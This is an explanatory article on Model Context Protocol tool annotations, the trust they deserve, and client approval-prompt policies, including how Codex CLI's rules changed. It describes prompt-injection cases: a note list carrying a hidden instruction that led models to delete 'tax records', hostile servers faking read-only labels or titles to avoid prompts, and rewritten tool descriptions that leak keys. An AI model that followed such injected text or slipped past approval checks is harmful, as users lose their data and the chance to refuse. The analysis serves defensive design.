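# Risk labels on AI agent tools and their use in deciding when to ask the user

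## Tool labels and approval prompts in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that lets AI applications discover and call tools that separate programs offer. A tool is a function that a language model can use to act outside the conversation, such as by looking up the weather, querying a database or deleting a file. Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024, and its latest version dates from 28 July 2026 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Since March 2025, a tool's definition can include tool annotations, which are optional fields that describe how the tool behaves, such as whether it only reads data or can destroy it. An application can use these labels to decide which calls to run immediately and which to hold until a person approves them.

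### How a call reaches a tool

A server, in MCP, is the program that offers tools and runs them on request. It may sit on the user's own machine or somewhere on the internet. The client is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or the coding assistant Claude Code; it runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls. (MCP's architecture documents call this application the host and keep "client" for a connector inside it, one per server. The project's blog uses "client" for the whole application, which is simpler.)

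The specification page on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), sets out the path of a call:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request.
2. The server returns its list. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language, a schema that defines the arguments the tool accepts and, if the server's author wrote any, annotations.
3. The model picks a tool from the list and fills in the arguments.
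4. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and those arguments.
5. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which the client passes to the model.

An approval prompt is a question, shown between steps 3 and 4, that pauses a call until a person allows or refuses it. After step 4, the client cannot control what the server's code does and sees only what it returns. The client's approval policy determines which calls run without a prompt, which need one, and which the client refuses outright. MCP leaves that policy to client developers and does not prescribe a particular way of interacting with the user.

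The labels arrive at step 2, before the model has chosen anything, so they describe a tool in general, not a call with particular arguments. They can also go out of date, because a server may change its list of tools. The July 2026 revision lets a client keep a copy of the list for a stated time (five minutes in the specification's example) and subscribe to notices of changes.

It makes sense to stop a call that the model picked because the model can pick one the user never wanted. It may have misunderstood the request. Worse, it may have been misled by prompt injection, which is text in a web page, an email, a calendar event or other content that leads the model to follow an attacker's instructions. According to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell the user's from an attacker's. The same post points out that annotations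 don't make the model ignore a malicious sentence. At most, they can help the client notice that the resulting call deserves an approval prompt.

A server can also ask the user a question through the client, a feature MCP calls elicitation. In the July 2026 revision, the server responds to a `tools/call` request with a request for input instead of a result. The client shows the question to the user, then sends the call again with the answer attached. Couchbase's documentation page *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls* describes a setting that makes its database server ask for confirmation this way before it runs certain tools.

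A question sent through elicitation may look just like an approval prompt to the user, but it appears only after the call has reached the server. The protection therefore depends entirely on the server's author having built it honestly, since a hostile server would skip the question. Elicitation is a useful extra check on an honestly built server, but it can't replace a prompt that the client controls.

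### The four hints and their defaults

There are five annotations. One is a display title, which has no bearing on risk. The other four are true-or-false fields whose names end in "Hint". The definitions below follow the current schema on the Python library's reference page, Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*.

| Hint | If true | If false | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | The tool may modify it | false |
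| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may be destructive | Its changes only add things | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | A repeat may have a further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside entities, as web search does | Its domain is closed, as a memory tool's is | true |

Under the schema, `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` are meaningful only when `readOnlyHint` is false, because a read-only tool changes nothing however many times it is called. The four true-or-false fields have sixteen combinations, but the eight with `readOnlyHint` set to true reduce to two, since only one other field still applies. A server can therefore describe a tool's risk in ten distinct ways.

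`openWorldHint` remains distinct from the other hints because it describes where the tool reaches and what it may bring back. A web search modifies nothing, but its results can contain a prompt injection. This hint also depends the most on where the server runs. According to the Model Context Protocol's post, "external" might mean anything beyond the local machine in one deployment and anything beyond the company network in another. The post advises treating whatever a tool considers external as a possible source of untrusted content.

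When a server leaves out a hint, the protocol's default applies, and all four defaults are the pessimistic value. A client that follows the protocol therefore assumes that a tool with no hints modifies things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. Any hint that departs from its default, such as `destructiveHint` set to false, makes the tool look safer. Setting `destructiveHint` to true only repeats the default. The only hints that could change such a client's behaviour are therefore reassurances, which a hostile author has a reason to falsify.

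According to the blog post, clients vary in how strictly they honour the defaults. One reason may be that the tool list doesn't include the default values, so programmers have to find them elsewhere. The Python library's model of the schema leaves an unset hint empty and gives the default in a comment beside the field. For the C# library, the Model Context Protocol's reference page *Class ToolAnnotations* states what to assume when a hint is missing. Python treats an empty value as false in a simple test, so a client that checks only `if destructive_hint:` treats every unannotated tool as non-destructive, the opposite of the protocol's default. The same check also gives the wrong result for `openWorldHint`, but the right one for the other two hints.

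### A worked example: the notes server

Suppose a server keeps a user's notes in a private store and offers four tools. `list_notes` returns the notes, `add_note` creates one, `set_title` replaces the title of an existing note, and `delete_note` removes a note for good. With descriptions and argument schemas left out, an author who labels them carefully might write:

```json
[
  {
    "name": "list_notes",
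    "annotations": {
      "readOnlyHint": true,
      "openWorldHint": false
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "add_note",
    "annotations": {
      "readOnlyHint": false,
      "destructiveHint": false,
      "idempotentHint": false,
      "openWorldHint": false
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "set_title",
    "annotations": {
      "readOnlyHint": false,
      "destructiveHint": true,
      "idempotentHint": true,
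      "openWorldHint": false
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "delete_note",
    "annotations": {
      "readOnlyHint": false,
      "destructiveHint": true,
      "idempotentHint": true,
      "openWorldHint": false
    }
  }
]
```

Take a cautious client that trusts this server and has the following approval policy:

```
replace every missing hint with its default
if readOnlyHint is true          -> run the call
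else if destructiveHint is true  -> prompt, with a warning
else                             -> prompt
```

`list_notes` runs immediately, without asking the user, because the policy checks `readOnlyHint` first and the tool is marked read-only. The policy never checks `destructiveHint`, which defaults to true because the tool's entry omits it. A client that checked `destructiveHint` first would warn the user about a destructive action every time the model listed the notes.

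For `add_note`, the client shows an ordinary prompt, ideally with the text of the new note. A less strict client might run the call without asking, because an unwanted note is easy to remove. In either case, the client should not retry automatically if the connection drops before a result arrives, because the first call may have worked and a second would create a duplicate note.

Labelling `set_title` takes some judgement. The new title replaces the old one, so on a strict reading of the schema `destructiveHint` should be true. Another author might reasonably choose false because losing a title matters little, and the schema has no value in between. With the strict label, the client prompts with a warning. It can safely retry after a dropped connection, since setting the same title twice has the same effect as setting it once.

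`delete_note` also gets a warning, and a good client names the note to be deleted. The tool is labeled idempotent because deleting the same note again has no further effect. The documentation for an MCP toolkit from Nuxt, a web framework, gives the same four values to a tool for deleting user accounts, with the same explanation.

Careful and honest labeling therefore gives `set_title` and `delete_note` identical labels, although losing a title is very different from losing a note. To treat the two tools differently, a client has to use information other than the hints.

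If the annotations are removed and nothing else changes, the policy's first line fills in the same four defaults for every tool. The client then shows the same warning for all four tools, whether they read notes or permanently delete them. It retries none of them automatically, and it treats the text that `list_notes` returns as though it might have come from a stranger. The user sees no difference for `delete_note`, which already required a warning, but `add_note` goes from an ordinary prompt to an alarming one. The largest change is to `list_notes`, which used to run without a prompt. The model will probably call it most often, since it needs to find a note before it can retitle or delete it.

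### The protocol's two rules

The Model Context Protocol specification's page on tools says that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, an arrangement known as keeping a "human in the loop". The page also recommends that applications make clear which tools the model can see, show when a tool runs and present confirmation prompts. For security, it advises clients to ask for confirmation on "sensitive operations", leaving each client to decide which operations are sensitive, and to show the user a tool's inputs before sending the call, in case the call would leak data.

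The second rule is that clients must consider annotations "untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". A note in the schema adds that clients "should never make tool use decisions based on" annotations from untrusted servers. The policy for the notes server therefore needs a first step that discards the server's hints if the server is untrusted. The client then treats the tools as unannotated, so an untrusted author gains nothing by setting `readOnlyHint` to true on `delete_note`.

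The rule on labels is a "MUST" and the rule on human control is a "SHOULD". In MCP's specification, as is common in internet standards, "MUST" in capitals marks an absolute requirement, while "SHOULD" in capitals allows exceptions for good reason. A client that runs some calls without a prompt therefore breaks no formal requirement, although it does depart from the plain advice on the Model Context Protocol overview page, which says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". Taken literally, that line would forbid running even `list_notes` without asking, but its "must" is in lower case, and the page gives these words their formal meaning only in capitals. The overview also says that the protocol itself cannot enforce its safety principles.

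Neither rule has changed since annotations were introduced in the revision of 26 March 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025, changelog). The tools page of that revision already contains both rules in their present wording, and the pages from November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2025) and July 2026 repeat them. Much else in the protocol has changed. For example, the July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake between client and server, so each request now stands alone (Model Context Protocol, 2026, release post). The wording on labels was a compromise after a dispute in 2025 over what use a client could make of a hint it cannot trust.

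None of these revisions defines "trusted server", although the second rule depends on that term. A company that runs its own servers behind a login has good reason to believe their labels, while someone who has just installed a stranger's server from the internet has hardly any. The specification gives no test for telling these cases apart, and it leaves open whether trust applies to the publisher, the particular version of the code or the user's decision to connect.

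Nearly a year after annotations were introduced, the Model Context Protocol blog reported that most clients in practice treated any installed server as trusted and drew no further distinctions. This leaves almost no untrusted servers for the rule to cover, because a client ordinarily receives labels only from servers that somebody has connected to it. Such a client believes labels from a stranger's server as readily as labels from the company's own.

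### Three sources for a risk label

A client that asks the user about every tool call doesn't have to decide when to ask, but people who must approve dozens of harmless reads soon stop reading the prompts. They then approve an unwanted deletion as quickly as they approve the reads.

To ask the user less often without guessing, a client needs some classification of what each tool can do. The labels described so far are server-declared, meaning that the server's author sets the hints and the client receives them with the tool list. The author is in the best position to know what the code does, but the approval prompt exists to protect the user from that same author's carelessness or malice. Many servers provide no hints.

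The client can also infer its own label from the tool's name (such as the word "delete" in `delete_note`), description or argument schema. It can also use the arguments of the specific call, which a label in a tool list cannot take into account. A client-inferred label does not depend on the hints, but it still depends partly on the server, because whoever wrote the hints also wrote the name, description and schema.

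A directory is a third party that lists servers only after review, and a directory-reviewed label is one that it has checked or assigned. For instance, a reviewer could call `list_notes` on a test account and see whether anything changed. The label's value depends on how thorough the review was and whether the server still runs the code that the reviewer saw. A registry, which people easily confuse with a directory, lists servers with the facts they declare about themselves, so a label found there is still only the server's own.

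## The case for ignoring labels from untrusted servers

The simplest way to handle a server-declared label is to discard it unless the client has an independent reason to trust the server. People who hold this view object only to letting an untrusted server's label decide whether the client asks the user. The person who first proposed the labels stated this view most bluntly.

### The dispute in 2025

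Tool annotations entered MCP through a pull request, a proposed change that other developers review. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote it, according to Dumbris's *MCP Tool Annotations*. During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wrote that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer answered that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. According to the Model Context Protocol blog post that quotes this exchange, he meant every annotation, "even `title`", but especially those that describe what a tool does.

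Hosmer could agree that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers and still want the labels. When one company writes both the client and the server, the client's developers know who wrote each label and can get a wrong one fixed. The answer to Spahr-Summers rules out using labels only when nobody can vouch for their author.

As a compromise, the project called every annotation a hint, made distrust the default, and let clients rely more on labels from servers they had reason to trust. This is less than Hosmer asked for, because a client can distrust a label and still display it. The same post advises client developers to treat labels from untrusted servers as "informational".

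The project's own texts differ on how much clients should distrust labels from untrusted servers. *Add documentation for tool annotations*, a change from early 2025, first tells readers not to rely on hints for security decisions, but ends by warning only against security-critical decisions "based solely on annotations". The word "solely" would let a client use a stranger's label as one input among several. The schema's note rules this out by telling clients never to base tool-use decisions on such labels. The NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, similarly complains that MCP as a whole has a flexible, underspecified design that gives implementers freedom but leaves it unclear how to use the protocol safely.

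### Why a read-only label needs an honest author

The argument for ignoring labels runs in five steps:

1. A read-only label matters to the approval policy because it removes the prompt that an unannotated tool would get.
2. Removing the prompt is safe only if the label is true.
3. A false label costs its author nothing. As gyorgy, in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, points out, the author types the label into the tool's definition and the server sends it, with no signature and no outside check along the way.
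4. A hostile author has the most to gain from a false label, since it removes the user's chance to refuse.
5. A client that can't tell honest authors from hostile ones should therefore act as if the label were missing.

The argument depends mainly on steps 3 and 4. A read-only label is evidence of safety only to the extent that harmful tools carry it less often than harmless ones. This is probably true of honest servers, whose developers sometimes mislabel tools but have no reason to err in one direction. On hostile servers, harmful tools will carry the label at least as often as harmless ones, because the label lets them run without the user being asked.

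Adding more labels doesn't solve this. The Model Context Protocol project has formed a Tool Annotations Interest Group, and according to its page about the group, there are six proposals for changing the annotations. One would let servers mark the data they return as private or sensitive. In gyorgy's view, such proposals let honest servers express more but don't help expose dishonest ones, because a server that gives false information in one field can also do so in another.

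A trusted server can also become unsafe after it is approved. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol gives clients no built-in way to check that a tool's definition or behaviour is unchanged since the user approved it. In one of its scenarios, a security team audits and approves a server, and weeks later an attacker breaks into it and rewrites a file-reading tool's description so that the model leaks secret keys. The catalogue recommends that clients store a hash (a short fingerprint) of each approved definition. This would reveal a rewritten description or a changed label, but not new code running behind an old definition, and the client can't inspect the code of a server on someone else's machine.

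### Hints and contracts

The Model Context Protocol post turns this argument into a test of whether a proposed annotation is useful without trust in the server. The display name, `title`, helps the user even when it comes from an untrusted server, and the worst outcome is a bad name. `readOnlyHint` is useless for its main purpose when it comes from such a server, because nobody should skip a confirmation based on a claim they don't trust.

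The post slightly understates the risk from titles. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Nuri, 2025) gives the specification's order for choosing a display name: the tool's own title field, then the title annotation, then the technical name. A hostile server could give `delete_note` the title "List notes", and a client that followed this order would show the user that title when asking for approval. Hosmer's "even `title`" looks right in that case. The schema's wording, on Model Context Protocol's C# reference page, also includes titles among the properties that may not describe a tool faithfully.

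The blog post also distinguishes between proposals that are hints and proposals that are contracts. A hint informs a decision and is useful even if some servers get it wrong, but a contract is useful only if it is true, so something has to enforce it. In the post, enforcement belongs to the authorization layer, the transport or the environment the code runs in.

By this standard, whether `readOnlyHint` is a hint depends on how the client uses it. It is a hint if the client uses it only to sort a menu or choose an icon. But a client that uses it to skip a prompt needs the value to be true, and the protocol does not enforce that. The post nevertheless gives skipping the confirmation dialog as its example of what `readOnlyHint: true` is for. The two passages are consistent only if something outside the protocol enforces accuracy, such as an employer who can make the server's author correct the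 label. There is usually no such enforcement for a stranger's server.

### Believing only admissions of danger

A softer version of the view treats the two directions of a label differently. The client believes an untrusted server when it labels a tool destructive and disbelieves it when it labels a tool read-only. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes: a hostile author has every reason to claim safety falsely and very little reason to claim danger falsely. (An author might overstate danger to wear the user down with warnings, but that is a roundabout attack.)

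The benefit of this one-sided rule depends on what the client would do without it. If the client would never prompt, the rule adds a prompt for each tool whose author labelled it destructive, which is an improvement. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source clients and agent-building libraries in their source code, and found that a destructive label changed nothing in 39 of them. Some of the 39 prompted with or without the label, and the rest did not prompt even when it was present. The rule would help users of the second group whenever the server is honest. It would not help with destructive tools whose authors left the label out, and the same study estimates that about 70% of destructive tools in MCP's official registry have neither a destructive label nor any confirmation step of their own.

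If the client follows the protocol's defaults and already prompts for every unannotated tool, a label marking a tool as dangerous adds nothing, except perhaps a reason to make the warning more prominent.

The rule doesn't remove a prompt in either case, because only a claim of safety could do that, and a client following the rule disregards all such claims. On the notes server, the client would keep asking the user about `list_notes` even if its author had labelled it truthfully. The one-sided rule can make a lax client stricter, but it doesn't help a client whose users are tired of prompts.

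The one-sided rule can also penalise honest authors. If a client treats a missing label more leniently than a warning, an author who labels a tool destructive faces more friction than one who leaves the field blank. Nuri reports a small example in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, which asks users to review what an open-world tool returns only if the server has explicitly set `openWorldHint` to true. A server that omits the hint avoids the review, even though the protocol's default for a missing hint is also true. Applying the cautious defaults alongside the one-sided rule fixes the incentive, but it brings back all the prompts.

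Read literally, the schema's note also forbids the one-sided rule, since adding a prompt because of a label is a decision based on that label. That is unlikely to be the intent, because an extra prompt takes some of the user's time but gives a dishonest server no advantage.

### Prompts built from the server's own text

The best objection to ignoring labels is that asking the user may not help, because a hostile server that lies in its labels can also lie in the tool names the user sees. According to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), clients display the tool's name, parameters and result for each call, sometimes collapsed so that the user has to click to see them. The server's author chose the name and defined the parameters. If a hostile server offers a tool called `list_notes` that actually deletes every note, the prompt will show only `list_notes`,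 with no arguments, and most people would approve it.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let *h* be the chance that a call is harmful, *s* the chance that a prompt stops it if it is, *L* the size of the loss and *c* the cost of showing the prompt, which covers the user's time and some wear on their attention. Running the call without asking has an expected loss of *h* × *L*. Asking costs *c* every time, and the harm still gets through with probability 1 − *s*, for a total of *c* + *h* × (1 − *s*) × *L*. Comparing the two gives a rule:

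```
skip the prompt when  h × s × L < c
```

The left side is what the prompt saves on average. The rule leaves out the cost of users refusing calls they wanted, which would count slightly against prompting. The figures below are invented, with each prompt costing the user 5 cents.

| Invented case | *h* | *s* | *L* | Prompt saves | Rule | Expected loss left after a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
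| Honest server, `list_notes` | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | $100 | $0.005 | skip | $0.005 |
| Honest server, `delete_note` | 1 in 100 | 4 in 5 | $200 | $1.60 | prompt | $0.40 |
| Hostile server, false `list_notes` | 1 in 2 | 1 in 50 | $1,000 | $10 | prompt | $490 |
| Unknown server, `list_notes` | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | $1,000 | $0.02 | skip | $0.98 |

On the honest server, the danger is that the model has misread the request or followed a prompt injection. The confirmation prompt for `delete_note` works well against both because it names the note, so a user who asked to delete an old draft will probably notice a request to delete their tax records.

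For the hostile server, the rule calls for a prompt because a 1-in-50 chance of stopping a $1,000 loss is worth more than 5 cents. But the prompt only reduces the expected loss from $500 to $490. The rule covers only whether to ask, and the sensible response to a server known to be hostile is to disconnect it.

A client rarely knows that, so the last row, where a stranger's server is probably fine but might not be, is closer to its real situation. The rule now favours skipping the prompt, which weakens the case for ignoring the label. The result depends heavily on *s*. With these figures, the prompt is worth showing only if users would catch the disguised deletion at least one time in twenty. Anyone who thinks users would nearly always click "allow" will see the prompt as a nuisance that protects almost nobody.

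Suppose an honest but careless developer copies the annotations from `list_notes` to `delete_note` and forgets to change them. The label is now false, but users can still tell from the name what the tool does, so a prompt would work as well as in the second row. A client that relies on the label skips the prompt, which saves 5 cents but gives up $1.60 of protection. Ignoring labels from unvetted servers therefore protects more against mistakes than against malice, although its defenders usually cite malice as the reason for it.

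A true label is therefore worth most when the server is honest and something has misled the model. Yao and colleagues tested this situation. Their test server offered `list_notes` and `delete_note`, and the user asked an agent to list the notes and delete the one titled "old draft". The returned list included an added instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. The researchers worded the instruction in four ways, including as a note from the owner and as a housekeeping rule, and tested five inexpensive models in four agent-building libraries that don't prompt the user by default.

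Each model had 80 runs in the condition where the server's only safeguard was its label. One model never attempted the extra deletion, and each of the others attempted it in 8 to 80 runs. All 180 attempts succeeded. The server's label was accurate, but the software between the model and the server did not use it.

In separate runs without an injection, two clients, Codex CLI and Crush, showed an approval dialog before the call reached the server, and cancelling the call prevented the deletion. An approval prompt can therefore stop such a call, but the experiment doesn't show how often real users would cancel, which is the quantity *s* in the calculation.

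A client that distrusts the label and prompts for everything would also have interrupted those 180 deletions. But it would prompt for `list_notes` too, so the prompt for `delete_note` wouldn't stand out. Needless prompts lower *s* in the calculation for the prompts that matter, because users stop reading.

### Limiting what the server can do

People who would ignore labels mostly recommend protecting the user with controls that work whatever the server claims, rather than with prompts. A sandbox confines a program to the files and functions it needs. Network limits stop it from sending data to destinations it has no reason to contact. Narrow credentials give it an account that lacks permission for dangerous actions. All three reduce the expected loss whether or not the user is asked, while a prompt for a disguised tool barely reduces it. The Model Context Protocol post takes the same position,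 and says that a guarantee against data leaks should come from sandboxing or network controls.

Nuri gives an example from a server for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The server has a read-only mode that hides every tool not labelled read-only. With three groups of tools switched on, this mode cut the list from 23 tools to 15. But one read-only tool in the default setup returns the user's configuration file, including login credentials. An agent that can also run shell commands could pass those credentials to the ordinary Kubernetes command-line program and change whatever it liked. The tool is labelled correctly, because it only reads, but its output can still enable an agent to make changes. Nuri recommends leaving that group of tools out and giving the server an account with only the permissions the agent should have.

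These controls matter even more for servers on the user's own machine. Wiz's *Research Briefing* compares installing a local MCP server to installing any other program from the internet. A hostile server can delete files as soon as it starts, before the model calls any tool. Neither a label nor an approval prompt is involved at that point, and only a sandbox would help.

The controls also have gaps. A client can't sandbox a remote server, because the code runs on someone else's computer, so the user can only limit the server's credentials and be careful about what data the model sends. A sandbox also can't distinguish a deletion the user wants from one they don't. A notes server that can never delete a note is safe, but it can't help someone clear out old drafts. Once the user lets it delete notes, it can delete the tax records too, so the client still has to decide when to ask.

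## The case for letting server labels decide when to prompt

Someone who asks an agent to clear out old drafts wants to be asked before it deletes a note, but not every time it reads the list. Server-declared labels give the client an easy way to tell these calls apart. Developers who base approval policies on labels know that a hostile author can falsify them, but they argue that most authors are honest and that a user who installs a server has already decided to trust it.

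### Installation as a decision to trust

This answer is fairly strong for a server on the user's own machine. A hostile server can delete files as soon as it starts, before an approval prompt could stop it, so a false read-only label gives its author very little extra power.

Remote servers fit the argument less well. A hostile one can't delete the user's local files when it starts, but it can misuse the data the model sends it and the accounts the user has connected to it. It can also return text containing a prompt injection that steers the model into harmful calls to other tools. A false label suppresses the approval prompt, which is the user's only chance to see the data before it is sent. Users therefore need a further reason to believe a remote server's labels, such as knowing the company that runs it.

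The post on the Model Context Protocol blog describes confirmation prompts as the most common use of labels. It also sketches a more ambitious use, in which a policy engine combines labels with other information. A company could require approval for every destructive tool, or block open-world tools in any session that has read private data. The labels wouldn't have to be perfectly reliable, because the engine could check them against other signals.

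According to the same post, developers of autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, while businesses want more labels than MCP has. The Tool Annotations Interest Group includes people from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic, which all build clients and servers. These companies need labels to warn their own users, and need other companies' clients to honour the labels they write.

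Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source clients and libraries and classed only one, Codex CLI, as deciding from labels whether to prompt for an ordinary call. Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, and its developers have changed their minds several times about what a label should do.

### Codex CLI's rule before and after February 2026

Codex first used labels for apps, which are ChatGPT's connectors to services such as Google Drive. Change #11787 extended the same label-based prompts to MCP servers that users add themselves. It also let users approve a tool from these servers for the rest of a session, and added the name of the server receiving the call to the prompt. *Agent IDE*, a fork of the Codex source code, includes a summary of the change.

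Codex then had this rule, where "is" means that the server explicitly sent that value:

```
prompt if readOnlyHint is false
          and (destructiveHint is true or openWorldHint is true)
```

On 20 February 2026, a developer with the handle colby-oai (2026), in *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls*, replaced it. This is pull request #12353:

```
prompt if destructiveHint is true
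otherwise, prompt if readOnlyHint is false and openWorldHint is true
```

Under the older rule, if a tool was marked both read-only and destructive, Codex ran it without asking the user. The developers knew this, because one of the project's automated tests set all three hints to true and checked that Codex would not prompt. The February change reversed the test's expected result.

The older behaviour had some support in the schema, where `destructiveHint` has no meaning for a read-only tool. But an author who sets both hints to true has probably made a mistake, and the client can't determine which hint is wrong. A prompt briefly delays the user if the tool only reads, and may save their data if it doesn't. However, a server whose software fills in every default explicitly would send `destructiveHint: true` with its read-only tools, and Codex would then prompt for all of them.

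The change also fixed a case that isn't in its summary. Suppose a developer sets `destructiveHint` to true on `delete_note` but leaves out `readOnlyHint`, which seems unnecessary given the tool's name. Under the older rule, Codex needed an explicit `readOnlyHint: false` before it would ask the user, so it would have deleted the note without asking, even though the server had correctly labeled the tool as destructive.

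By November 2026 Codex had a much more cautious rule. According to Yao and colleagues, who read the source code, it prompted for every call unless the tool's labels were either read-only and not destructive, or non-destructive and closed-world. The table gives the outcome at each stage. A dash marks a hint that the server left out, and `idempotentHint` did not affect the outcome at any stage.

| `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `openWorldHint` | Before 20 February | From 20 February | November 2026 |
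|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false or – | any | run | run | run |
| true | true | any | run | prompt | prompt |
| false | true | any | prompt | prompt | prompt |
| – | true | any | run | prompt | prompt |
| false | false | true | prompt | prompt | prompt |
| false or – | false | false | run | run | run |
| – | false | true or – | run | run | prompt |
| false | – | – | run | run | prompt |
| – | – | – | run | run | prompt |

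In the first row, "not destructive" includes read-only tools that have no destructive hint. Yao and colleagues' wording could also be read more strictly, so that these tools would still trigger a prompt, but that reading would fit the schema badly.

The bottom row changed the most in practice because it covers every unannotated tool. The protocol's defaults treat such a tool as potentially destructive, but Codex ran it without asking under both earlier rules. Those rules also discouraged honest labelling. If the developer of an email tool correctly set `readOnlyHint` to false and `openWorldHint` to true, Codex would ask the user before every message, but it would run the same tool without asking if the developer had left it unlabelled.

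### The dispute over tools with no labels

The cautious default was in place by April 2026, and it broke unattended runs. Codex can run "headless", for instance in an overnight script, with nobody there to answer a prompt. Yao and colleagues told headless Codex to delete a note on their test server, which required approval. It refused in all three versions of the server they tried, although the deletion was the whole task.

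When nobody is available to confirm a deletion, refusing it is defensible. But on an unannotated server, the same rule also blocks reads. An overnight job that only has to summarise the user's notes would fail at its first call to `list_notes` because the server's author had never added a label.

Pull request #16632, opened in April, proposed letting tools with no labels skip approval. It closed in May without merging.

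The complaint behind the proposal was reasonable. A missing label usually means that the author didn't know about labels or didn't bother, so the client can't infer much from it about what the tool does. But the change would have brought back the bottom row of the February rule. Codex would have prompted for a `delete_note` with a truthful warning but run an identical, unlabeled `delete_note` without asking. Unless limited to headless runs, the change would also have removed prompts that people at their keyboards could have answered.

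Users already had a narrower way to get an unattended job through. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*, a page of the Codex documentation, describes approval modes that a user can set for a whole server and override for a single tool. For the notes server, the configuration might be:

```toml
[mcp_servers.notes]
default_tools_approval_mode = "prompt"

[mcp_servers.notes.tools.list_notes]
approval_mode = "approve"
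```

If `approve` means that the user has approved the tool in advance, the overnight job can read the notes, and Codex will refuse to change them while nobody is there. In effect, the user has written the missing label. This works well for a server with four tools the user understands, but less well for someone who has just connected a server with forty tools and doesn't know what half of them do.

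Prompts can also annoy users who are present. In *Codex playwright mcp needs approvals in latest update*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user reported that Codex had begun asking for approval before using Playwright, a server that controls a web browser. The user had already selected "Full Access" and wanted to turn the new prompts off. Support suggested that additional browser or tool checks might be responsible and advised updating Codex. Labels may not have caused those prompts, but the user clearly expected "Full Access" to cover MCP tools as well as commands and files.

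### Auto, prompt, approve and writes

Codex now has four approval modes for tools: `auto`, `prompt`, `writes` and `approve`. OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of its sample configuration file, lists them and shows `auto` as the default for apps. Neither that file nor the documentation page on MCP defines the modes. The meaning of `prompt` is clear enough from its name, but published accounts disagree about what `auto` and `approve` mean.

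Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.144.0 Release Guide* (2026) says that `auto` approves everything silently, but contradicts this by saying that a destructive label requires approval in every mode. Vaughan's companion guide, *The Writes Mode*, says instead that `auto` prompts for tools whose hints signal risk and runs unannotated ones without prompting. This description matches the code of February 2026, which may be its source.

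According to OpenAI's security page, *Agent approvals & security*, a destructive label on an app or MCP tool always leads to a request for approval, even if the tool also has a read-only hint. So `auto` can't mean that Codex approves everything. The page doesn't cover unannotated tools. The best evidence on those comes from Yao and colleagues, who traced the default path in the code and found that Codex prompted. Their live runs of Codex gave the same result.

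According to the release guide, `approve` makes Codex block a tool unless somebody has approved it beforehand. OpenAI's examples suggest that it instead lets the tool run without asking the user. One example sets a browser server to `prompt` but makes an exception for its `open` tool, which it sets to `approve`. Another does the same for a tool named `search`. These exceptions would make very little sense if `approve` meant "block this".

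Even then, `approve` may not guarantee that a call runs. Matin's *add(core): arc_monitor* connected MCP tool calls to a safety monitor that receives the proposed call and relevant parts of the conversation. The monitor can block the call or send it to the user for approval. OpenAI's "always" allows no exception, so it is also unclear whether `approve` overrides a destructive label.

According to Vaughan, the developers merged Codex's `writes` mode on 7 July 2026 as pull request #30482 and shipped it two days later in version 0.144.0. In this mode, Codex runs a tool without asking if the tool is labelled read-only and not also labelled destructive. It asks the user before running any other tool, including tools with no labels.

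Compared with `auto` as it stood in November, this changes the outcome only for tools labeled as adding things without destroying any and staying within a closed domain. On the notes server, `add_note` is such a tool, and `writes` would ask before running it, whereas `auto` would not. The two modes give the same result for the server's other three tools.

In a made-up session, an agent tidies a collection of notes by listing them six times, adding two, changing three titles and deleting one. The table counts the prompts the user would see, first with the careful labels from the worked example and then with no labels, assuming the user approves each call individually.

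| Mode | Prompts with careful labels | Prompts with no labels |
|---|---|---|
| `prompt` | 12 | 12 |
| `writes` | 6 | 12 |
| `auto`, November 2026 | 4 | 12 |
| Label rule of 20 February 2026 | 4 | 0 |

With careful labels, the February and November rules treat this server the same way. Without them, the February rule allows all twelve calls, including the deletion, while the November rule stops all twelve, including the six harmless reads of the list. The labels are useful only under the November rule, and only if the author wrote them.

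The other difference between `auto` and `writes` is whether one approval can cover later calls. In `auto`, Codex lets a user approve a tool for the rest of the session. In the made-up session, this would reduce the four prompts to two, one for changing titles and one for deleting. According to Vaughan, `writes` doesn't offer this option, so each call that might change something needs its own approval.

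That restriction matters most during a prompt injection. Suppose the user lets Codex delete "old draft" and, tired of questions, approves `delete_note` for the session. The model then reads a hidden instruction to delete the tax records as well. In `auto`, Codex would delete them without asking because of the first approval. In `writes`, it would ask again, and the prompt would name a note that the user never mentioned. This helps only if the user reads the prompt, which is less likely in a mode that asks more often.

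Vaughan recommends `auto` for unattended pipelines because nobody is there to answer the prompts that `writes` produces. If Yao and colleagues read the code correctly, this helps only with some servers, because `auto` would also hold an unannotated or destructive tool for approval. A run that called one would get no further than theirs did.

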